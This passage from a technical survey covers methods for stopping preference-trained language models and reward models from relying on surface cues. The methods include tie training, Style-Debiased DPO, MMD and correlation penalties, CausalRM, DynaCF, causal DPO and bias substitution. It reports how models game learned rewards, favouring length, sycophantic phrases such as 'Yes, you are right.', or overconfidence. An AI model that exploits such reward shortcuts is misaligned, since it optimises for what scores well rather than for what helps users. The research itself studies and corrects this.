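| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

With informative ties, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. A small positive weight on the irrelevant details could explain this. If those details are almost exactly the reverse of value, the weight shrinks every difference between hotels but rarely changes which one scores higher, whereas details unrelated to value can tip a close comparison either way. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that the model had learned to penalise new buildings and large lobbies.

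The tie-trained models received the ties in addition to all the ordinary pairs, so they trained on more data. The extra data is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because both kinds of tie added the same amount and the informative ones helped more. Adding more ordinary pairs also had not helped the neural network. A more direct control would be a language model trained with as many extra ordinary pairs as there were ties.

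The hotel experiment used near-ties, so the responses do not have to be exactly equal in value. But it used a synthetic task and a one-billion-parameter model, and Moya and colleagues say the next step is to test on natural preference data.

### Ties compared with conflict pairs

A conflict pair weakens a known cue more than a tie does, because its label always goes against the cue, while a tie's label does so only half the time. Suppose the care-home developer has 100 ordinary pairs, of which 5 are conflicts. In the linearised theory, adding about 7 more conflict pairs is enough to make the model prefer protection in mild conflicts, whereas it would take about 26 ties to do the same.

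The main advantage of ties is that they can also weaken cues nobody has identified. Two equally good responses may differ in length, tone, layout and many smaller habits at once, and balanced labels break the link between each of these and being preferred. However, ties only affect cues that differ within at least some of the pairs. If both responses in every tie follow custom, the ties don't change the model's preference for custom.

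The loss on ties is also lowest when the cue doesn't affect the model's preference, so adding more ties won't push the model past that point. If a developer adds too many conflict pairs, the model can learn to disfavour the cue.

Another option is to use correctly labelled pairs in which one response is only slightly better than the other in value. If the better response follows custom in half of these pairs, they weaken the cue about as well as ties do, and they also teach the model a little about the value. But deciding which of two nearly equal responses is better takes work, and a judge is most likely to be swayed by a surface cue when the responses are this close.

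A small bias in the judge can cancel much of the benefit. Suppose a judge picks the winners of the nearly equal pairs, which make up 25% of the care-home data. If the judge chooses the customary response more than about 53% of the time, the linearised optimum again favours the customary response in mild conflicts. Above about 76%, the convention weight is higher than it would have been without these pairs. Choosing the winners at random avoids this problem because the judge then decides only which pairs to include.

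### When the judge cannot recognise a tie

A critic might object that this still leaves too much to the judge. If people overrate customary responses, they will also misjudge which responses are equally good. They may rate a customary response as equal to an unconventional one that is better.

The researchers accept that equal pairs may be hard to find in some domains, but they say that near-ties are good enough and that tie training addresses ambiguous data rather than wrong labels. They add that a careful judge can still correct for a hasty one. Responses that look equally good after close study may look very different at first glance, and training on them reduces reliance on first impressions, though it cannot remove a bias that the careful judge shares.

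The care-home model illustrates this limit. If the judge treats following custom as worth half a unit of protection, the judge will rate two responses as equal when the one that breaks with custom protects the resident better by half a unit. Training on such pairs pushes the convention weight towards half the value weight instead of towards zero.

With 25% of these biased ties, the linearised weights are 0.29 on protection and 0.32 on custom. The custom weight is well below its original 0.51, but the model still scores custom slightly above protection in mild conflicts. The developer would need about 30% ties, instead of 21%, to reverse that order. If the judge treated custom as worth a full unit, no number of ties would be enough, because the judge itself would be indifferent in a mild conflict.

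### Ties for a convention that sometimes matters

A developer can make an equal-value pair that differs in length by padding almost any response. But two responses that differ in whether they follow a custom are tied only in situations where following it makes no difference. The care home's procedure usually does some good, so simply including it in one response and omitting it from the other usually doesn't produce a tie.

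The prompt can remove those differences. Suppose a resident has a small graze that the duty nurse has already seen, cleaned and written up. In one response, the carer should ring the duty nurse again, as the procedure requires, and then apply a plaster. In the other, the carer should apply the plaster now. Both protect the resident equally well, so the pair is a plausible tie. If the nurse had not seen the graze, the customary response might be better, because the nurse might notice that the resident had also hit her head.

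Wrongly labelling pairs as ties has the opposite effect from the biased judge's mistakes. If following the procedure protects residents but the developer labels the pairs as ties, training pushes the model to treat that benefit as worthless. With enough of these pairs, the weight on custom becomes negative to offset the benefit. People who know why the procedure exists should therefore check the ties.

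A developer may not want the weight on custom to reach zero, even when every tie is genuine. Staff would find an assistant with no preference for custom unpredictable, because it would depart from the procedure in about half of the cases where nothing else separates the responses. At 25% ties, the care-home model still has a convention weight of 0.26, so it follows custom when two responses are equally protective and departs from it when protection requires. This is arguably better than indifference if the convention is useful, but the model's score in mild conflicts is only +0.04, so a small error could reverse its preference.

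### Where ties come from and which ones to use

Annotators already rate some pairs of responses as equally good. The researchers believe some companies collect these pairs but leave them out of training. A developer could also ask a model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, and have a person or another model check the result.

Moya and colleagues also suggest using responses to other prompts. RRM, a related method for training reward models, takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. This requires no knowledge of the cues, but the two responses generally differ in content too. The theorems do not cover such pairs, because the pairs affect the value weights as well as the cue weights.

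In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues ask which ties are worth including. A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two responses. The researchers therefore train a first model on ordinary pairs and use it to score candidate ties. They then train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the best ties.

They rank the ties in two ways. The first estimates each tie's *influence*, the amount by which adding it would reduce the model's reliance on cues. For tie $j$, let $m_j$ be the first model's margin and $d_j$ the difference in cues. The influence is

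$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j \big\rangle$$

Here $N$ is the number of ordinary pairs, and $E$ is the reliance measure introduced earlier, the mean square of the cues' contribution to the margin. The matrix $K_s$ describes how strongly the ordinary pairs resist a change in the cue weights. The $\tanh$ factor gives the strength of the tie's push, and the term in angle brackets shows whether that push reduces reliance. A tie can have negative influence, meaning that adding it would increase reliance. Choosing the ties with the largest influence is optimal when their total weight in training is small.

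Calculating influence for a language model takes a lot of compute, so the second ranking uses only the size of the margin, $|m_j|$. The researchers prove that this is, on average, the best ranking based only on margins if the cue differences follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary pairs.

They tested both rankings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task was a new version of the hotel problem. In the other, the chosen response was always the safe answer to a potentially harmful request, and they inserted blue diamond emojis as the cue. The safe answer usually had more diamonds in training and fewer in the reversed test. Removing all the diamonds from a safe answer produced an exact tie.

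| Ties added | Hotels, correlation reversed | Emojis, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

Without ties, the model scored 30.5% on the reversed hotel test. Selecting ties by margin worked about as well as selecting them by influence on hotels, and better on emojis. On both tasks, 500 large-margin ties worked better than 750 random ones. Selection also helped in a single run with Qwen3-4B, a larger model, which scored 62.6% on hotels with the 500 largest-margin ties and 27.2% with 500 random ones.

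In the emoji task, safety is correlated with an emoji cue during DPO training, and the two are then separated. Adding equal-value pairs (ties) improved the model's choices but did not fully solve the problem. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy was 75.5% when the correlation was reversed and 92.6% when it matched training. Without ties, accuracy in the matching case was 96.1%. It fell with ties because the model relied less on a cue that was still useful there. On the hotel task, adding ties caused no such drop.

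The researchers also tried adding ties to a model that had already trained on the ordinary pairs. With 100 ties, this worked better than fresh training. With all 2,000, it worked worse, reaching 80.2% accuracy on the reversed hotel test compared with 95.3% for fresh training. The extra training improved the model's accuracy but did not reduce its sensitivity to irrelevant details, since its preferences between tied hotels remained stronger, on average, than before. A developer should therefore measure margins on new ties as well as accuracy on conflict pairs.

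Selecting ties by margin does not ensure that they are reliable, and it may make unreliable ones more harmful. The researchers built the ties in these experiments to be truly equal. If fallible judges had chosen the ties instead, a large margin could reflect a real difference in quality that the judges had missed. Selecting by margin would then favour false ties. For a convention, these could be the cases where following the procedure matters most.

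Moya and colleagues leave open how to build a pool when the cue is unknown, how many ties to select, and whether the method works on natural preference data.

### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

Some preference datasets already contain pairs of equally good answers, but always label the same kind of answer as preferred. *Style-Debiased DPO* (September 2026) addresses this problem in models that have learned new facts from documents but do not always recall them when asked. To improve recall, a developer can use DPO with a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. But the model's answer is often factually correct and differs from the reference only in style, so ordinary DPO makes correct answers less likely.

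The method uses another language model to judge whether each rejected answer is factually wrong. If it is, the pair keeps its label. If the two answers differ only in style, the method reverses the label and gives the pair a weight of

$$w = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. Suppose two pairs out of five have a factual difference and three differ only in style. The weight is then $\tfrac{2}{3}$. The two ordinary pairs push towards the reference style with a total strength of 2, and the three reversed pairs push away from it with a total strength of $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$. The style signals cancel and the factual signal remains. This holds exactly for the average gradient at the start of training, if the difference in style is the same in every pair.

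The researchers tested the method on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles that the model had to answer from memory. About two thirds of the preference pairs differed only in style. Accuracy was 56.2% before preference training, and ordinary DPO raised it to at most 56.8% across nine combinations of settings. The new method reached 59.2% at its best point in the main run and averaged 58.6% across three runs. SamPO, a version of DPO that corrects for length, reached 57.3%, so correcting for length explained only part of the gain.

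The difference was larger on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year. In this test, 85% of the pairs differed only in style. Ordinary DPO lowered the accuracy of a Llama model from 88.5% to 73.8%, while the new method raised it to 98.2%. Ordinary DPO also made Qwen and Gemma models worse, while the new method made them better. Each of these results comes from one training run, and a language model judged the answers without human checks.

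The method finds ties automatically, whereas in tie training the developer has to find them. But it replaces random labels with deliberately one-sided ones, which cancel only the mean bias, not correlation leakage. In the care-home example, if the developer added enough ties labelled against custom to bring the average cue difference to zero, the linearised optimum would have weights of 0.61 on protection and −0.58 on custom. The model would then penalise custom almost as strongly as it rewarded protection. A fifth as many ties would bring the weight on custom to zero.

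*Style-Debiased DPO* relies on limited training to keep the model close to its starting point, where the cancellation holds. The style still changed, which shows that the style signals did not stay in balance. On QuALITY, the average answer grew from 28 words to 200 at the best point in training and 382 at the end, when 14% of the answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Some of the change was useful, because in the longer answers the model often recalled relevant parts of the story before choosing an option.

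The researchers did not try random labels on the same style-only pairs. That experiment would show whether one-sided labels work better than tie training. Tie training needs no estimate of how many ties the data contain and does not assume that every pair has the same difference in style.

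## Changing the reward model or the loss

Tie training changes the data but not the loss. Other methods keep the preference pairs and change how a model learns from them, by adding a penalty to the loss, dividing up the model's internal representation, or giving some pairs less weight. Some require the developer to label the cue in every response, others need only a set of edits that remove it, and one doesn't require the developer to specify a cue. Most were designed for reward models, not DPO.

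### Penalising cues that the developer has named

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from an ideal called *counterfactual invariance*. A reward model is invariant to length if a response would have received the same score had it been longer or shorter but otherwise the same. Training for this directly would take responses that differ only in the cue, which are hard to produce. The researchers therefore settle for a weaker condition, that rewards have the same distribution whatever the value of the cue. Their loss is

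$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\,P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

The method sorts responses by the cue into bins, such as short, medium and long, and $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. An unconditional version of the penalty compares all responses across bins, while a conditional version compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses, and rejected only with rejected.

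The main test used an artificial cue. Each prompt asked a question and tentatively suggested the correct answer. The researchers inserted "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response with 80% probability and at the start of the rejected one with 20% probability. They fitted reward models to these pairs, used PPO to train Llama-3 8B against each reward model, and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

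This measure can make a small change look large. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of containing the phrase, all 50 would contain it for only about 22% of prompts. The user's suggestion was always right, so the experiment tests for a stock phrase, not for agreement with false beliefs.

In a second artificial test, Wang and colleagues altered collections of reviews so that all the positive ones involved a particular concept, such as food. Both penalties reduced the resulting bias on restaurant reviews. On film reviews that mentioned the concept, the conditional penalty lowered average accuracy from 73.9% to 57.6%, while the unconditional one raised it to 88.0%. The researchers do not explain this trade-off. They also tested length, a natural cue. Policies trained with either of their penalties generally did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

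The unconditional penalty causes errors when the cue and the value are correlated. In the care-home example with 95% agreement, customary responses protect residents better than the alternatives by 1.8 units on average. A reward model that rewarded only protection would therefore violate the condition that customary and other responses get the same average reward. To meet that condition, a linear model would need a weight on custom of −1.8 times its weight on protection, and it would then misrank every mild case where custom and protection agree, which is 47.5% of all pairs. The conditional penalty avoids this as long as the chosen responses protect residents equally well whether or not they follow custom.

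PRISM, the method of Ye and colleagues, handles several cues at once. It does not discover them, because the developer lists the features in advance, and simple rules or GPT-4o score each response on them. Its loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta r-\lambda_1 K)\big] + \lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the reward for the chosen response minus the reward for the rejected one, and $\Phi_j$ is the score on feature $j$. The similarity $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have nearly the same feature scores. Subtracting it means that such pairs need a larger margin, which gives them more influence on training. $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, so this raises a pair's weight by at most about a tenth. The last term penalises correlation between the rewards and each feature within a batch.

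All the cues in this study occurred naturally. PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary reward model built on Llama-3 8B and 87.0% for the best rival method. On RM-Bench it scored 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on different data.

PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, yet it ranked only 46.9% of the hard pairs correctly, against 46.6% for the Skywork model. A reward model can have near-zero correlation with these cues across a whole benchmark and still rank conflict pairs poorly.

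### Restricting what the representation contains

Correlation detects only straight-line relationships. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replace it with *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With $c$ for the model's predicted preference and $b$ for the cue, they aim to maximise

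$$I(c;\,x,y_1,y_2) - \lambda\, I(c;\,b)$$

Neither quantity can be calculated exactly. A bound on the first gives the ordinary reward-model loss. To limit the second, the method trains a small classifier to predict the cue from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. For length, the classifier predicts whether the chosen response is the longer one. Training alternates between the classifier, which gets better at detecting the cue, and the reward model, which adjusts its representation to make the cue harder to detect while still learning to rank the pairs.

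In the test on natural length bias, the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. Llama 3.1 8B trained with PPO averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks with the new reward model, compared with 63.3% with a public Skywork reward model and 63.9% with the best earlier length-debiasing method. Because the correlation fell so little, it is unclear how much of the gain came from reducing length bias.

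Li and colleagues ran two further tests with inserted cues. In the first, they added "Yes, you are right." to 40% of a training set, attaching it to the better response 70% of the time. On test pairs where the phrase was attached to the worse response, their reward model was 88.6% accurate, compared with 82.6% for an ordinary one. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the whole representation without naming a cue, reached 87.2%, so most of the improvement did not require a label for the phrase. In the second test, they added formatted pairs using Zhang and colleagues' recipe. The preference for bold text was 89.0% in an ordinary reward model and 51.2% in theirs.

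They also added the penalty to DPO. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against its starting version was 44.1% after plain DPO, 46.6% after a length-controlled variant and 49.1% with the new penalty. Average length fell from 701 tokens under plain DPO to 685 with the new penalty. This is direct evidence that penalising a named cue can help DPO, but the evidence covers only length.

CausalRM, the method in Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, requires no list of cues. It divides the model's representation of a response into a "causal" part, $z^c$, and a "non-causal" part, $z^{nc}$. Training combines four pressures:

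- The reward depends on $z^c$ alone.
- A bottleneck limits how much information $z^c$ can carry.
- A decoder has to rebuild the original representation from both parts together, which discourages the model from simply discarding information.
- An adversary tries to predict the preferred response from $z^{nc}$, and the encoder learns to make it fail.

The adversary removes from $z^{nc}$ anything that predicts the label, including shortcuts. In the care-home data, custom predicts 95% of the labels, so the adversary would remove custom from $z^{nc}$. The decoder still needs that information, so training favours storing it in $z^c$, where it can affect the reward. The loss therefore does not guarantee that the two parts contain what the researchers named them for.

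CausalRM still outperformed the baselines in experiments. On unfamiliar dialogue data, it ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 59.7% for an ordinary reward model and 60.7% for GoalRM, the best baseline. A policy trained against CausalRM answered 74.0% of familiar kinds of mathematics problem correctly, compared with 67.8% with the ordinary model and 72.5% with GoalRM. These tests used natural data, so the gains may not all come from reduced reliance on surface cues.

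Yang and colleagues tested a known cue by inserting "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in the training data. In the test set, they inserted it before 30% of each. Compared with training on clean data, average accuracy on familiar dialogue data fell by 11.4 percentage points for the ordinary model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. InfoRM has the bottleneck but not the split, so compression probably accounts for much of the improvement. The test is also fairly gentle because, if the insertions were independent, just 21% of test pairs had the phrase on the rejected response alone.

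### Reducing the weight of pairs that depend on the cue

A reward model's reliance on a cue can change during training. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measure it as training proceeds. Before training, they use preset rules to make versions of each chosen response with the same content but different formatting, verbosity, tone or stock expressions. During training, the current model scores these versions against the rejected response. A pair's sensitivity $s$ is the average change in margin, plus a penalty for each edit that reverses the ranking. In the main experiments, the pair's weight in the loss is

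$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1-s)$$

If removing the formatting lowers a pair's margin from 0.9 to 0.4, for example, its sensitivity is 0.5 and its weight falls to 0.5.

This effectively changes the mix of training data without adding any. Suppose an editor could remove custom from the care-home responses without changing their substance. The edit would reduce the margin in an ordinary pair, so that pair would lose weight. A conflict pair would keep its full weight because its chosen response contains no custom to remove. With 5% conflict pairs, reducing the weight of the other pairs to 0.43 would give conflicts about 11% of the total weight, enough for the simplified loss to favour protection in mild conflicts. But as the model relied less on custom, the ordinary pairs would regain their weight and the correction would weaken.

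Liu and colleagues compared DynaCF with ordinary reward-model training on the same data, which contained only natural cues. DynaCF raised accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0% with Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% with Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed. Calculating the sensitivities only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's accuracy on hard pairs to 38.5%, below the 41.3% baseline. At that point, the reward model has not yet formed the preferences that the edits are meant to reveal.

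DynaCF needs no cue labels, but its rules can test only the kinds of cue their designers anticipated. It also edits only the chosen response, so it can miss a cue that affects the score of the rejected one. The researchers did not train a language model against these reward models, so the gains may not carry over to RLHF.

### Adjusting DPO for the setting of the judgement

Sometimes the data record why judgements differ. In the hh-rlhf data, annotators looked for helpfulness in some conversations and harmlessness in others. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), the labels come from votes in 18 Reddit communities, each with its own norms. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, treat these settings as *confounders*, meaning common causes of the prompts and the labels. They apply a standard correction from causal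 inference called backdoor adjustment. With $u$ for the setting,

$$P_{\text{adjusted}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sum_u P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,u)\,P(u)$$

The formula takes the preference within each setting, then averages across settings, weighting each by its overall frequency regardless of where the prompt came from. It is valid only if the developer has recorded enough of the common causes to block their influence.

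To apply it to DPO, Le and colleagues add a description of the setting to the prompt and average the DPO loss over several settings. This takes about twice as much computation on hh-rlhf and up to 18 times as much on SHP, unless training samples only some of the communities. They report better results than ordinary DPO and β-DPO, a variant that adjusts $\beta$ during training. The confounders occur naturally in the data and are not inserted phrases.

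However, the loss does not quite match the formula. Each pair has a label from only one setting, but training also inserts the other settings and keeps the same winner. A pair that annotators judged for helpfulness therefore appears with the same label under the harmlessness setting. Because the inserted setting is unrelated to the label, a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data would minimise this loss by ignoring the setting and reproducing the original preferences, which is also the target of ordinary DPO. The loss may still be useful as data augmentation, but estimating the adjusted preference would require learning each setting's preferences from that setting's own labels.

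The adjustment also accounts for the circumstances of a judgement rather than the features of a response, so it cannot directly reduce a preference for longer answers within a single community.

### When removing one cue strengthens another

Ties that vary only one cue can shift weight to another cue, and correcting the reward carries a similar risk. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call it *bias substitution* when the correction shifts behaviour towards another cue without improving true quality.

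Removing the reward for one feature can change how much RLHF shifts a correlated feature. Suppose that a model's answers vary in length and confidence, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. The reward model gives 1 point for each unit of length and each unit of confidence. If the features are normally distributed and $\beta=1$, the ideal RLHF solution raises both averages by 0.5, because the two rewards partly offset each other. If the developer removes the reward for length, average length instead falls by 0.5 from its value before RLHF, and average confidence rises by 1, twice as much as with both rewards.

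Lamparth and colleagues looked for this effect by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward model's score. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the largest penalty, with four random seeds each.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
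| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

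It is less certain that optimisation moved from length to confidence. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty may remove it even if the reward model does not favour confidence, and shorter answers may leave less room to recall facts. Training with the length penalty but no reward for confidence would help separate these explanations. The penalty was also fixed rather than estimated from the reward model's actual length bias. At the largest setting, cutting 34 tokens raised the reward by 2.7 points.

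A length penalty also did harm in Li and colleagues' comparison, but in a different area. Accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K was 76.0% with the penalty and between 83.6% and 84.8% with the other reward models. The side effects of a correction may therefore be hard to predict from one experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published method that removes the overall correlation between reward and length after training. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average absolute correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But when answers to the same prompt were compared, four of the five models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of those the effect of length was stronger than before the correction. Only comparisons within a prompt affect which answer a policy learns to give. An overall correlation can hide these within-prompt effects, which may be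 why PRISM failed on hard pairs despite near-zero correlations.

A proof in the paper generalises the evaluation problem. It uses four starting models for which a correction looks identical on a fixed set of test responses, even to an evaluator who knows the true quality of every response. Yet training against the corrected reward gives a different outcome for each model: quality improves with no change in other cues, improves while another cue shifts, fails to improve while another cue shifts, or gets worse with no such shift. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

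To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to train a model or select responses with both the original and the corrected reward, then compare quality and the other cues. The researchers prove in a second theorem that this comparison is sufficient if the developer can measure true quality and has a complete list of the spurious features. In practice, the developer could still miss a change in an unlisted cue. None of the 30 published methods the researchers surveyed came with all the necessary measurements.

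The concern applies most directly to penalties on a single cue, including penalties added to DPO. PRISM covers more cues, but optimisation can still shift to a cue outside its list. CausalRM and DynaCF do not target a named feature, so the theorem does not describe them exactly, but high accuracy on fixed pairs is incomplete evidence for them too. The tests of CausalRM and of Li and colleagues' method include trained policies, but they would be more informative if they also tracked features such as confidence.

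### When the norm carries information

When the cue is a convention, correcting for it can be a mistake. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two ways in which removing a cue can lower quality. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one would help, or the cue may carry real information that the reward model needs. Changing the strength of the correction does not generally solve the second problem.

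Suppose the hidden benefits of the care home's procedure are worth 0.3 units of protection. An improvised response looks 0.1 units better than the procedure, but is 0.2 units worse once those benefits are counted. A reward model that has to ignore custom will score the improvised response higher. The developer would have removed the reliance on custom as intended, but residents would be less safe.

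Definitions that classify whole features as spurious or relevant handle such cases badly. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious only if true quality does not depend on it once the other features are known. Custom sometimes matters, so their framework counts it as relevant everywhere and would not flag a model that relies on it too much. PRISM's list carries the opposite risk because, besides length and sycophancy, it includes helpfulness, which many preference datasets are meant to teach.

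Averaging across communities can also erase a legitimate norm. If 90% of people in one forum prefer a formal answer and 20% in another do, the equally weighted average is 55%. A model trained to match that average would favour formal answers only slightly in both forums, although each forum has a clear preference.

DynaCF would probably not affect what a model learns from a convention such as "call the duty nurse", because its edits must preserve a response's content and that instruction is content. A pair with no valid edit keeps its full weight, so the method retains the information in the convention but does not correct excessive reliance on it.

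A developer could instead restrict the penalty to situations where custom makes no difference, such as the graze that the nurse has already treated. The preference labels would determine the role of custom everywhere else. But finding those situations takes the same work as choosing ties, so adding the ties to the data may be simpler than changing the loss.
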